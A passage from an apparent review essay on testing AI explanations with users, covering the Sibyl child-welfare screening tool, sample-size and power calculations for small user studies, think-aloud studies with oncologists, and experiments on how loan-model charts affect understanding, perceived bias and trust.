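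Participants also struggled with entries like "child has siblings: False". Sibyl now turns these into true statements, such as "child does not have siblings". In the design phase, the team had already replaced "feature" with "factor", the screeners' own word. They had also avoided calling contributions "positive" or "negative", because a higher risk score is bad news to a screener.

Better wording could not fix every problem. One participant saw a long blue bar for two parents with missing dates of birth and could not imagine how the missing dates could be protective. The bar may have accurately reflected a pattern the model had learned from the county's records, but it made no sense as a reason to think a child safe. Zewe reports a related example from Zytek, in which three earlier reports of abuse can lower a child's score if the average child in the database has more. A screener who sees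 this may stop trusting a model that is working correctly. Zytek and colleagues conclude that understandable inputs may matter more than a simple model, since even their regression confused people.

One or two attentive users were enough to reveal each of these faults. Zytek and colleagues do not report testing the revised screens, so it is unclear how well the fixes worked.

### Questions the test left open

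Every participant saw both the score and the explanations. No group saw the score alone, so the study cannot show whether or how the explanations affected trust. The design therefore does not support Zewe's statement that the details page "generally increased their trust". The 19 screeners in the other session did use the score alone, but they worked in teams and gave their opinions in interviews, so their answers cannot serve as a baseline for individual ratings. The 73 analyses also come from only 13 people, who had been helping to design the tool.

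The researchers also did not test the screeners' understanding. They did not ask screeners to predict a score, say which of two factors counted for more, or explain what the score measures, although confusion about the score's meaning was one of the four problems they had set out to solve. A screener could therefore have called every view helpful while wrongly believing that a score of 18 out of 20 meant a 90% chance of abuse.

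The data were artificial, so the cases had no real outcomes to check the decisions against. The study therefore measured the trust and reliance that screeners reported, but not whether their trust was calibrated or whether they relied too much. Zytek and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure decision quality. They also suspect that the order of the factors could affect judgement, since a list that starts with protective factors may leave a different impression from one that starts with risks. Randomly assigning screeners to one order or the other would test this.

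### What happened afterwards

In October 2021 the researchers still planned to measure how Sibyl affected decisions in real cases before preparing to deploy it, according to Zewe. By then a large randomised trial of a risk score was under way in Colorado, apparently in the same county. Its entry in the AEA RCT Registry, a public register of economics experiments, lists four planned groups: no tool, score with explanation, score only and explanation only. The explanation would have combined factor contributions with a sandbox, like Sibyl's. But the partner agency asked for a simpler trial for practical reasons, and the trial's researchers dropped both groups with explanations.

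*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports results for 4,681 children whose families came to the agency's attention between November 2020 and March 2022. Screeners could see the score for a random selection of families. They knew what kind of information went into it, but the tool did not show reasons for individual scores. Children whose scores were visible to screeners had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. A wider index of harm fell by 0.05 standard deviations, a small change that was only just statistically significant (p = .046). The teams investigated children with high scores no more often than before, so they were not simply following the score. Their discussion notes suggest that it helped them concentrate on information the model did not have, such as recent changes in the family.

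This is much stronger evidence about decisions than the Sibyl study offers, and it shows that professionals can benefit from a score without seeing the reasons behind it. It doesn't show whether explanations would have increased the benefit. The trial's model used only past records, not the new report. If the Sibyl model worked the same way, the screeners who complained that it had ignored a key fact were right.

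Screeners elsewhere have reacted to risk scores much as the Sibyl participants did. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of team discussions in Douglas County, also in Colorado. Workers paid attention to very high and very low scores but disregarded those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they attributed it to the model's reliance on historical data and lack of context, and they rarely changed their decision. In *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) found that a similar score in a large western county made teams less likely to investigate low-risk reports, but mostly in the first months. A test with seven cases per person cannot detect whether an effect fades over months.

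The MIT group rebuilt Sibyl as a general system and applied it to wind turbines, where engineers have to decide whether a warning about a worn brake pad justifies sending someone up the tower. Zytek, Wang and colleagues (2023) describe this work in *Lessons from Usable ML Deployments and Application to Wind Turbine Monitoring*. They kept the factor contributions as one of the main views and, at the engineers' request, brought back the similar-cases view. The objection to that view had been about the ethics of judging families, so it does not apply to turbines.

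The group had also changed its mind about formal user studies, which it now argued take up too much of busy people's time and miss much of the complexity of real decisions. It planned instead to put the system into use and compare one to three months of ordinary work with similar periods in the past. Brake pads fail only about once a month across all the turbines, so counting failures would take too long, and the share of warnings that engineers investigate further looked like a more practical measure. But that share could rise simply because engineers had become more credulous. And if the model and its explanations are introduced together, a comparison with earlier months cannot separate their effects.

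The group later turned to explanations in words, because some users find SHAP charts hard to read. *Explingo* (2024) uses one language model to turn the SHAP contributions into a short narrative and a second to grade the narrative for accuracy, completeness, fluency and conciseness. According to *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), the narratives did particularly well on accuracy and completeness but were sometimes too long. With automatic grading, the researchers can check narratives in many fields without recruiting experts, but they can't learn from it that a professional finds a particular factor absurd, as the Sibyl participant did with the missing dates of birth.

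## What a test with about thirteen users can show

Thirteen participants is normal for a study in which researchers watch people use an explanation interface and analyse their comments. *A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users* (2024) counts eight earlier studies of this kind, with a median of 11 participants. Seven had between 9 and 13, and the other had 32. Samples of this size reveal most of the common faults in an interface but are much too small to measure how many people trust a model or how much an explanation changes their trust.

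### The chance of finding a fault

Suppose that a share *p* of all users would misread a certain chart. Each participant then has a chance of 1 − *p* of reading it correctly, and the chance that all *n* participants read it correctly is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that at least one of them misreads it, so that the designers see the fault, is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Share of users affected | 5 participants | 13 participants | 30 participants |
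|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 83% | 99% | over 99% |
| 10% | 41% | 75% | 96% |
| 5% | 23% | 49% | 79% |
| 1% | 5% | 12% | 26% |

A test with thirteen users will almost certainly reveal a fault that affects three users in ten. It has a 75% chance of revealing one that affects one in ten, and about an even chance of revealing one that affects one in twenty. These probabilities hold only if the observer notices every misreading and the participants resemble the eventual users and are independent of each other. Thirteen colleagues who took the same training course may all read a chart the same way, in which case they will reveal fewer faults than these probabilities suggest.

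A fault that affects a fifth of users has about a 5% chance of staying hidden in thirteen sessions (0.8^13 = 0.055), so thirteen sessions without a misreading do not prove that the screen is clear. For rare but dangerous misreadings, such as taking a high risk score for a low one, designers need many more participants or a different kind of check.

### Estimating how many people trust the model

If 10 of 13 participants say they trust a model, the best estimate for all users is 77%. The uncertainty around it is large. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95% of repeated studies. For a share *s* observed among *n* people, a common version, the Wilson interval, is

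(*s* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

When 10 of 13 participants say they trust a model, the 95% Wilson interval for the share of all users who trust it runs from about 50% to 92%. The result is therefore compatible with trust from only half of users or from nearly all of them. If 100 of 130 participants had said yes, the interval would run from about 69% to 83%. To measure the explanation's effect on trust, researchers would still need a comparison with people who did not see it.

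### Effect size and power

Researchers usually express such a comparison as an effect size, *d*, which is the difference between the two group averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how spread out individual scores are). If trust ratings on a seven-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.2, *d* = 0.22 means the averages differ by about a quarter of a point, and *d* = 1.7 means they differ by about two points.

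Statistical power is the chance that a study will find a statistically significant difference if a real difference of a given size exists. Peters and Carman (2023), in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, give the usual settings, a 5% risk of a false positive and 80% power. With these, a study that compares two groups needs roughly

*n* per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² ≈ 15.7 / *d*².

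The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Halving the effect to detect quadruples the number of people needed. The table shows the smallest effect that different designs can detect with 80% power, with a small correction for tiny groups.

| Design | Smallest detectable *d* |
|---|---|
| Two groups, one of six people and one of seven | 1.7 |
| Two groups of ten | 1.3 |
| Thirteen people who each try both versions | 0.85 |
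| Two groups of 98 | 0.4 |
| Two groups of 325 | 0.22 |

Having everyone try both versions helps because each person serves as their own comparison. But people who have seen both screens can guess what result the researchers hope for, and the first screen may influence how they rate the second. In this design, *d* is the average change divided by the standard deviation of individual changes, which equals the ordinary *d* if people's two ratings correlate at 0.5.

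If an explanation raises trust by *d* = 0.22, a test with groups of six and seven users has about a 7% chance of finding a significant effect. With groups this small, a difference must reach about *d* = 1.2 to be significant, so any significant result would exaggerate the size of the true effect more than fivefold. Roughly one in six significant results would wrongly suggest that the explanation lowers trust.

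*Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* reports an online study that used a power analysis to set its sample size. The target was 190 people, and 196 completed the study. All of them saw accuracy figures for image classifiers, and 100 also saw a visual map of the images each classifier was unsure about. The two groups differed by *d* = 0.17 in satisfaction, 0.07 in trust and 0.26 in distrust. The paper calls the difference in distrust significant, but its p-value of .070 is above the study's threshold of .05. With about 98 people per group, the study could reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 or more. The results make a large effect on trust unlikely, but a small one is still possible. The same participants clearly distinguished a better classifier from a worse one (*d* = 0.70 with the accuracy figures), which suggests that a difference between two models is easier to detect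 than a difference between two explanations.

### Why 73 ratings are not 73 people

Participants often rate several cases each, which makes a test look larger than it is. The 13 screeners who tried Sibyl supplied 73 ratings. A screener who dislikes computer scores will probably rate all seven cases low, so the seventh rating adds little to the first six.

Statisticians measure this overlap with the intraclass correlation *r*, the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between people. If each person gives *m* ratings on average, a total of *N* ratings carries about as much information as

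*N* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

independent ones. In the Sibyl test *m* is 73/13, or about 5.6. If *r* is 0, because people differ no more from each other than from themselves, the 73 ratings count in full. If *r* is 0.5, they are worth 22. If *r* is 1, because everybody repeats the same answer, they are worth 13.

This makes every percentage in such a study less precise. Screeners found the list of factors helpful in 67 of the 73 analyses, or 91.8%. Treating these as independent gives an interval from 83% to 96%, but with an effective number of 22 it widens to between 73% and 98%. More cases would hardly have helped, because with *r* at 0.5 even a thousand cases per screener would be equivalent to only 26 independent ratings. Researchers can avoid treating the ratings as independent by averaging each person's ratings first and analysing the 13 averages, or by using a statistical model that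 includes differences between people. If everyone judges the same few cases, those cases are a small sample too, and a different seven families might have produced different ratings.

### Ten oncologists think aloud

Small tests are most useful when they collect more than ratings. In a think-aloud test, participants say what they are thinking while they do a task. The psychologists Ericsson and Simon developed the method for laboratory studies of reasoning and argued that, with careful instructions, speaking slows people's thinking slightly but does not change its course.

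Anjara, Janik and colleagues (2023), in *Examining explainable clinical decision support systems with think aloud protocols*, used the method to test a program that predicts whether lung cancer will return after treatment. They invited 20 oncologists from one hospital. Eleven agreed, and the researchers excluded one who had helped to develop the model. The explanation showed a few earlier patients who had influenced the prediction, with their clinical details.

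Each doctor joined a video call and practised thinking aloud by talking through their choice of shoes that morning. The researchers corrected anyone who analysed a past decision instead of voicing their thoughts. After a one-minute introductory video, the doctors saw a patient's risk score, then the same score with the explanation, and then a complete screen for a more complicated patient. The researchers asked only what the doctors were thinking and reminded them to keep talking if they fell silent. They ended with five questions with two possible answers each, such as whether the system was confusing, and two questions about using and recommending it. The think-aloud sessions took 13 to 18 minutes.

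Seven of the ten said the explanation confused or misled them. Several thought the program had compared the patient with only the two or three people on the screen, although the developers had drawn on a group of 1,348. One asked for "the original information from the total group of patients". Another complained that a heading like "cardiopathy" might mean a grave illness or a harmless, well-controlled arrhythmia. Doctors wanted to change the treatment on the screen and see how the risk changed. Only four found the system useful as it was, and three would have recommended it to a colleague.

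The developers had already spent months collecting the oncologists' wishes in meetings and emails, but no one had formally asked for details such as how to show the model's accuracy. Anjara and colleagues conclude that having the oncologists think aloud guided the design much better than this. Their conclusion is convincing when the aim is to find faults. If an explanation makes seven out of ten oncologists believe that a score rests on two patients, the 95% interval for the share misled runs from 40% to 89%, and the explanation needs changing anywhere in that range.

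The study gives much weaker evidence about trust. It reports that participants did not trust the score without the explanation, but none of its questions measured trust, and everyone saw the score first. Opinions also varied. One doctor said that "only knowing the 61% is not enough", while another said the risk score was what mattered and the rest was extra information that not everyone would use.

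After six sessions the researchers judged that they had reached saturation, the point at which further participants add no new ideas, but they still ran the remaining four. Saturation is a common reason for stopping a study of this kind, but researchers can judge it only from the ideas that have already come up. A concern that one oncologist in ten would raise has only a 47% chance of appearing in six sessions. The ten doctors also worked in the same department and met regularly, so their opinions may not have been independent. Most of them were speaking a second language. People can voice only the thoughts they are aware of, so the method may miss a quick habit of following the score.

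### Twenty users of DashAI

*Explaining AI Without Code* used a usability test and questionnaires to study explanations in DashAI, open-source software that lets people train machine-learning models without programming. DashAI's developers added three kinds of explanation. One ranks the inputs by how much the model's accuracy drops when their values are shuffled, another plots how the prediction changes with one input, and the third shows SHAP scores for a single case. Ten novices and ten machine-learning experts used them in sessions of about an hour. Half of each group created and studied the explanations one after another, and the other half worked with all three at once.

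All 20 users opened the explanations and produced and interpreted the ranking of inputs. Eighteen succeeded with the plot, 16 with the SHAP chart and 18 in comparing all three. Because four users failed with the SHAP chart, the designers can examine it next. The 95% confidence interval for the SHAP chart's success rate among all users runs from 58% to 92%.

The conclusions about trust have weaker support. The paper concludes that explanations improved people's confidence in the system and their sense that it was predictable. But, as in the Sibyl test, everyone saw the explanations, and the study reports no earlier trust ratings for comparison. Satisfaction did not differ significantly between the two ways of working (p = .38), and the novices' higher satisfaction was not significant at the usual threshold either (p = .082). With ten people in each group, the study was likely to detect only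 an effect of about *d* = 1.3 or larger. The analysis of novices and experts also reduced each person's average to "high" or "low", which discards information that a small study needs.

The trust questionnaire had an alpha (internal consistency) of only 0.60, which the paper calls questionable, compared with 0.74 for the satisfaction scale. One likely cause is that the questions covered four different things, including people's familiarity with such systems and their general tendency to trust, which an hour with a new chart is unlikely to change. Inconsistent answers also make real differences look smaller. At a reliability of 0.60, a true effect is multiplied by √0.60, or 0.77, so *d* = 0.50 appears as 0.39, and researchers need about two-thirds more participants to make up for this.

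### How often researchers justify their samples

Peters and Carman reviewed 220 studies of explanations, published between 2012 and July 2022, to check whether researchers had chosen their sample sizes deliberately. In 88.2% of the studies, they found no reason for the number of participants, not even a practical one such as a limited budget. None of the 27 purely qualitative studies mentioned saturation or any other reason. Only 5% of the 220 studies were described by their researchers as preliminary or exploratory.

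Even so, 68.2% of the papers drew conclusions about people or users in general. One example is "People prefer item-centric but not user-centric or socio-centric explanations." Peters and Carman would put this in the past tense and write "participants". Their test is strict, since they classified a whole paper as overgeneralising if it contained one broad sentence. They found no significant link between broad conclusions and larger samples in the quantitative studies (p = .061). Among the peer-reviewed papers alone, however, broader conclusions were associated with larger samples (p = .027), so this part of their criticism is less secure than their point about missing justifications.

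Many papers on explainable AI do not test their explanations with people, but estimates of how many vary widely. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) found 18,254 papers in a database search. Of these, 253 had terms such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment" in the title or abstract, and 128 of those 253 (0.7% of the total) had tested an explanation with people. The true figure must be higher, because the search terms did not include "user study", the most common name for such a test. *Position* (Pičulin, Petek and colleagues, 2025) analysed 607 papers with user studies, nearly five times as many as the 128 in the earlier count. Suh and colleagues themselves cite a review of 300 papers from leading conferences in which one in five tested with users, but they argue that even if their count were ten times too low,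 the share would be only 7%.

Both reviews also criticise the quality of the tests. Thirteen of the 128 papers did not report how many people took part, and several relied on two or three experts. Some researchers simply asked participants whether they found the method explainable, or compared it with an obviously worse alternative. Pičulin and colleagues found that most studies could not be reproduced and poorly represented real users and real use. Most also did not compare the explanation with a baseline or a placebo explanation, which looks like an explanation but carries no information about the model.

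Medical studies have the same problems with even fewer participants. *Evaluation of Explainable AI by Medical Experts* (Babakov, Rezgova and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 42 papers from 2018 to 2023, most of which had at most ten specialists. None of the researchers had registered their plans in advance, and 29 papers had no statistical test. Sixteen evaluated an explanation without comparing it with anything. In 24, the specialists gave opinions about the explanations but made no decisions about patients. Half of the papers reported a positive effect and a third a mixed one. Because many lacked comparisons or statistical tests, it is hard to tell how many of the positive results reflect a real benefit.

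### The case for small expert samples

There are also good reasons to use small samples. The most practical is that experts are scarce, and Babakov and colleagues attribute the small numbers in medicine to clinicians' workloads. A sample can also be small in absolute terms but large compared with the group that will use the tool. Ten of the 20 oncologists whom Anjara and colleagues invited took part. If those ten had been chosen at random and the conclusions concerned only the 20 invited, the standard correction, √((20 − 10)/(20 − 1)) = 0.73, would reduce the uncertainty by about a quarter. But the ten volunteered, and they may have been more interested in AI than the colleagues who declined.

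Another reason is realism, because extra participants reduce random error but cannot correct for having the wrong participants. The volunteers who tried Sibyl said they relied on the score far more than the screeners did, so testing ten thousand volunteers would have given a precise estimate of volunteers' reported reliance rather than screeners'. Peters and Carman found a related gap in 107 of 152 studies of laypeople, which gave no sign that researchers had asked whether participants had a technical background. Very large samples can also make a trivial difference statistically significant.

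Small studies also leave time to talk with users. A questionnaire with a thousand answers might have shown that oncologists rated the explanation 3.1 out of 5 for clarity, but not that they thought it compared the patient with only two other people. Peters and Carman accept small samples for exploring usability and getting quick feedback on whether at least some users understand an output, but object to drawing general conclusions from them. A team with access to only 13 experts can still report every fault it finds, give intervals with its percentages and leave the effect on trust to a larger experiment.

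### AI models as stand-in participants

When participants are scarce, language models might replace them. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) tested this in *Beyond Proxy Metrics* by giving 14 AI models adapted versions of five published experiments with people. In one, participants learned to predict whether a driver was over the alcohol limit, with or without explanations. In the other four, they classified people's incomes with an AI's advice, chose training data to improve a diabetes model, rated how likely they were to watch a recommended film, or said whether they would follow a plan for getting a loan. The researchers replaced the alcohol task with an invented one because the models probably knew the real formula.

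The test was whether the models' results ranked the explanations in the same order as the human results, even if the averages differed. Spearman's rank correlation measures this, with 1 for the same order, 0 for no relation and −1 for the reverse. The average across all models and studies was 0.65. GPT-5 mini had the best overall score, 0.88, and Gemma 3 27B had the worst, 0.31, with an interval that included zero. Newer models were not consistently better. Claude 4.8 Opus matched the human order exactly in the learning and income tasks but scored −0.5 on the diabetes task.

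These correlations are weaker evidence than they appear, because three of the five experiments compared only three conditions. Three conditions can come in six orders, and a random order would "trend positively" with the human one half the time. The learning task gives better evidence, because eight of the 14 models reproduced the human order exactly, whereas guessing would produce about two matches. But the human results in that task were close together, at 63.6%, 61.4% and 59.0% correct answers, and the study's intervals don't account for uncertainty in their order. In the loan task, the researchers checked only whether the models gave lower willingness ratings to plans that required bigger changes, and did not compare those ratings with people's ratings of the same plans.

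Sampling a model repeatedly does not add independent participants, as Kenny and colleagues note about the 77 sets of film ratings they collected from each model. They found that a model's ranking usually stops changing by 100 responses, but it may still differ from the human ranking.

None of the five experiments measured stated trust, so the results do not show that a model can predict whether an explanation will make people trust a system. The researchers also did not test whether testing with models reveals the same misreadings as testing with users. The models agreed with people more often when the human results were further apart (a correlation of 0.54 across 26 comparisons). They are therefore least dependable for small differences, which a test with 13 people will also miss. Kenny and colleagues suggest using the method to compare candidate explanations before trying the most promising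 ones with people. They do not expect it to replace user testing.

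## Charts of a biased loan model: more understanding, less trust

In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) asked 818 people to use explanation charts to judge a model that recommends loans. Those who understood the model better tended to trust it less. The model favoured men, and people who could read its explanations were more likely to notice.

### Six charts for the same loan decisions

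The researchers collected 26 charts from 20 software tools. They described each chart with 27 yes-or-no design features, such as whether colour shows the direction of a factor's effect on the prediction, or whether the chart gives the size of that effect as a number. They then picked six charts, from five of the tools, that together covered most of the designs.

Four of the six are feature attributions. A SHAP waterfall plot starts from a base value and adds an arrow for each factor until it reaches the prediction, so for Ines it would climb from 0.40 to 0.62. A SHAP force plot shows the same information in a single bar. The LIME chart has bars pointing left or right, a table of the applicant's details and a small chart of the model's probabilities for each outcome. ELI5 lists the contributions in a coloured table.

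With the other two charts, the reader has to work out how much each factor counted. A ceteris-paribus (CP) profile plots how the prediction would change if one fact changed and the rest stayed the same. Ines's curve for missed repayments would fall from 0.62 at two to 0.47 at none. Anchors gives a rule under which the model nearly always makes the same decision, along with examples that satisfy or break it.

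All six charts explained the same seven decisions. The model had learned from census data on income and used five facts about each applicant: age, education, occupation, weekly working hours and sex. In a test it approved 24% of men and 1.4% of women. The decisions concerned three men, three women, and a man and a woman who differed only in sex. Only one of that pair got the loan. Each participant saw only one type of chart. Most knew little about machine learning, though 22 called themselves experts.

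After each decision, participants answered three comprehension questions: whether the model would approve the loan, which factor had the most predictive power, and which factors pushed the model towards yes or no. The researchers defined trust as believing the model to be accurate and being willing to rely on it. They asked people how far they trusted the model to decide on a loan for themselves and for others, whether it was accurate, whether they trusted its training data, and whether computer models can be trusted to make human decisions. These answers measure stated trust, since nobody had to act on the model's advice. Four more questions measured perceived bias, for example whether the model was fair and whether it included potentially discriminating factors. The researchers added up each person's answers over the seven decisions.

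| Chart | Tested understanding | Perceived bias | Stated trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP waterfall | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
| SHAP force | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
| ELI5 | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
| CP profile | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
| Anchors | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

Ranking the charts by trust gives exactly the reverse of ranking them by perceived bias. People trusted the model most with the CP profile, where they saw the least bias, and least with the SHAP force plot, where they saw the most. The ranking for understanding matches this pattern less closely, but people trusted the model most with the two charts they understood worst.

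The comprehension scores partly reflect the choice of questions. A CP profile is not designed to show which factor mattered most, as Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge, so their tutorial taught participants to read a curve that moves more as a sign of a stronger factor. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) count this inference as a misreading, because the curve shows what changing a value would do, not how much the applicant's current value contributed. The CP profile might well have scored near the top on a quiz about the effects of changing a fact about the applicant.

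### How understanding could lower trust

Among the 438 people who saw these six charts, those who scored higher on the test of understanding tended to have less trust (correlation −0.28). The link is reliable but weak, since understanding accounts for only about 8% of the differences in trust.

The researchers then used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the link between understanding and trust was explained by perceived bias. Each extra point of understanding was associated with 0.27 more points of perceived bias, and each point of perceived bias with 2.35 fewer points of trust. Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect of −0.63, so someone who scored ten points higher on understanding would be expected to score about six points lower on trust because of the bias they noticed. The direct effect of understanding on trust was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero.

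This analysis is consistent with people seeing the bias and therefore trusting the model less, but it can't prove that this happened. People who already distrusted the model may have been quicker to call it unfair. The two sets of questions also overlap, because someone who thinks a loan model is unfair is unlikely to trust it with other people's loans. Nobody judged the model without a chart, so the comparison shows that some charts produced less trust than others, but not whether any chart lowered trust compared with seeing only the model's decisions.

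### Changing the chart or the model

Three follow-up experiments tested cause and effect by changing one part of the chain at a time. The first added exact contribution figures that appeared when people moved the mouse over the CP profile. The second kept the chart but replaced the model with a fairer one. The third kept the biased model and compared a chart meant to make the bias less noticeable with one meant to make it more noticeable. The table gives the effect sizes (*d*).

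| Change | Tested understanding | Perceived bias | Stated trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution figures added to the CP profile | +0.68 | +0.22 | −0.26 |
| Fairer model, same chart | −0.16 | −0.33 | +0.44 |
| Bias less noticeable, same model | −0.07 | −0.27 | +0.20 |

All the effects on trust went in the predicted direction, and Kaufman and colleagues report each as highly significant (p < .001). For the smaller effects, such low p-values are hard to reconcile with the group sizes. With about 76 people in each group, a difference of *d* = 0.20 would usually give a p-value of about .2, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.1 to 0.5. The reported values would be easier to explain if the analysis had treated each person's repeated answers as independent. The evidence for the effect of the fairer model is stronger, with an interval from about 0.1 to 0.8.

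Another weakness of the first experiment is that the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two versions. For comparison, they reused the group that had already seen the ordinary CP profile in the six-chart study. Still, the gain in understanding is large, and printing the figures takes little effort.

The fairer model used a different type of algorithm and was trained to approve similar shares of men and women, and of older and younger people. People's trust rose when the model became fairer, as *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* requires for trust to be warranted. But fairness may not be the only reason. Participants trusted the model far more (*d* = 1.26) when they expected it to lend to them, or to refuse them correctly, than when they expected neither. Changing the approval rates also changed the model's decisions, and some participants may have just liked the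 new ones better.

### More trust in the same biased model

The third experiment is the most troubling for anyone who measures success by trust. Both groups judged the same decisions by the same biased model, and their comprehension scores were almost identical. Yet the group with the less revealing chart saw less bias and trusted the model more.

The less revealing chart contained nothing false, and it offered more information than the other because a CP profile popped up whenever someone moved the mouse over a factor. The other chart was simpler and had no numbered axes. The researchers chose these features because charts with alternative outcomes had been associated with low perceived bias in the six-chart study, and because participants had found axes unhelpful. The extra curves may have produced the result by drawing attention away from the bar for the applicant's sex. But the two charts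 differed in several ways, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered.

Suppose a bank tests two screens, finds that customers understand both equally well, and keeps the one with which customers' trust is higher. If the model is biased, the bank may have unintentionally picked the screen that makes the bias harder to notice. A comprehension quiz would not reveal the mistake, since scores hardly differed in this experiment. The bank would have to ask people directly whether they noticed the bias, preferably using a model known to be biased.

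The groups were small, so the evidence for this effect is weak, but a larger experiment also found that presentation changes how much weight people give to fairness. In *My Model is Unfair, Do People Even Care?* (Gaba, Kaufman and colleagues, 2023), 1,326 people played 48 rounds of an investment game, each time choosing between a model that had earned the same return for men and women and a biased model with a higher average return. In one round, the fair model returned 50% to everyone, while the biased one returned 40% to men and 80% to women. People chose the fair model more often when they read the returns as text than when they saw them in a bar chart. The researchers had expected this, because printed numbers make differences easier to work out, whereas bars draw the eye to the largest value.

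A warning label does not fully solve the problem. In another experiment, Gaba and colleagues labelled one of the models as biased, and people chose it less often even when it was the fairer one. They responded to the most visible sign of bias, whether or not it was accurate.

### Would a fair and accurate model lose trust too?

If understanding lowers trust only because it reveals bias, a clear chart of a fair model should not lower trust, and might raise it. The near-zero direct effect in the mediation analysis is consistent with this prediction, but Kaufman and colleagues did not test it. They compared a fair and a biased model using one clear chart, and several charts using the biased model, but did not compare a clear chart with an unclear one for the fair model. A test would need four groups, one for each combination of chart (clear or unclear) and model (fair or biased). If clear charts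 help people calibrate their trust, the difference in trust between the two models should be larger with the clear chart.

A clear chart may also reduce trust in even a good model, by showing reasons that look wrong when the model is right. Some participants considered the fair model discriminatory just because sex and age were among its inputs. All 19 non-binary participants across the versions of the survey judged both models discriminatory. The Sibyl screeners had a similar problem with missing dates of birth that counted in a family's favour.

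People trusted the fairer model more than the biased one, although it was right slightly less often (79.0% against 81.4%). They weren't told either figure and couldn't work it out from a chart of seven single decisions. An explanation can show that a model uses a person's sex without showing how often the model is wrong. The extra trust may have been justified by the model's fairness, but not by its accuracy.

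### The admissions experiment

*Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2019) reports the university admissions experiment mentioned earlier, in which understanding improved but trust did not change. The researchers showed 199 people an algorithm that sorted applicants to a master's programme into four groups, from "strong reject" to "strong accept". To build it, they invented 100 applicants based on a real university's statistics, judged each one and trained a simple model on those judgements.

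The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five groups. The control group got only a list of the facts the algorithm considered. The other four groups each used a different explanation interface. Two were interactive, so people could change details such as an applicant's test scores and watch the decision change. The other two only let people browse 20 fixed applicants. One interface of each kind also had a bar chart showing how the weighted facts added up to the decision.

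Everyone then took a 12-question quiz. People can guess from general knowledge that better grades help an applicant, so the researchers hid the names of three of the facts to prevent such guesses. They asked, for example, what would happen if "Unnamed Attribute 1" rose from 40 to 70.

| Interface | Correct answers out of 12, compared with control | Trust on a 7-point scale, compared with control |
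|---|---|---|
| Interactive, with bar chart | +2.87 | +0.05 |
| Interactive, without bar chart | +2.31 | +0.24 |
| Fixed, with bar chart | +1.34 | +0.24 |
| Fixed, without bar chart | +0.55 (not significant) | +0.02 |

The control group averaged 4.63 correct answers, so the best interface raised the score by more than half. People using it also took about seven minutes longer. Trust in the control group was 4.46 out of 7, and none of the four interfaces changed it significantly. But with about 40 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. The interval for the largest difference in trust runs from about −0.3 to 0.8 points.

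Participants' comments suggest why better understanding didn't increase trust. One person thought the algorithm was reliable but was "still uneasy about the idea of a machine making the final decision". Others wanted a chance to argue their case, or expected a human to recognise exceptions. A chart of the algorithm's weights can't resolve these objections, because they are about whether an algorithm should decide at all. Some participants also disliked the hidden variable names, and one complained that the "mystery variables" had a lot of weight. Every group saw these variables, so they can't explain the differences between groups, but they may have lowered trust in every group.

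The results of the two experiments are compatible. Trust fell after the loan charts showed participants something objectionable about the model. It stayed about the same with the admissions interfaces, which showed nothing so obviously wrong. This comparison is only suggestive, because the experiments used different tasks and trust questions. But both are evidence against using stated trust in place of a test of understanding.

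### Feeling that one understands

Self-rated understanding is not a good substitute either. In the loan study, its correlation with tested understanding was only 0.33. In the admissions experiment, people with more technical experience rated their own understanding higher and trusted the algorithm more, but they did no better on the quiz. People with a bachelor's degree did better on the quiz but did not rate their understanding higher. The bar chart of weights improved quiz scores without making people feel they understood more. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the chart may have shown people how complicated the algorithm was.

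People tend to overestimate how well they understand things, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. Rozenblit and Keil showed it with everyday things like bicycles and zips, according to *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026). In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues looked for this illusion in people without technical training who saw explanations of single predictions. *Irresponsible Counselors* reports that the participants felt they understood the model but were poor at predicting its decisions in new cases.

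An explanation that makes people feel they understand more may also raise their trust. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026), 128 people rated seven charts, once without an explanation and once with one written by the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. With the explanation, self-rated understanding rose from 3.61 to 3.96 out of 5 and trust from 3.76 to 4.01. Nearly all of the gain in trust was associated with the gain in self-rated understanding. But the researchers did not test whether anyone had understood the charts, so the explanation may have improved people's understanding or only their confidence.

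The researchers had also told the language model to end its text by saying how the explanation helps users, including any improvements in accuracy. For a heat map of a circuit board, it added that such maps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. That sentence alone could lead a reader to trust the prediction more without understanding the heat map.

### Reading too much into a correct explanation

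People can also understand an explanation correctly and still draw false conclusions from it. Ines's missed repayments raised her score more than her debt did (+0.14 against +0.11). According to her counterfactual, which is true, she would have got the loan if she had owed £3,000 instead of £9,000. But the counterfactual does not rank the reasons for the refusal, so she might wrongly conclude that debt was the main one.

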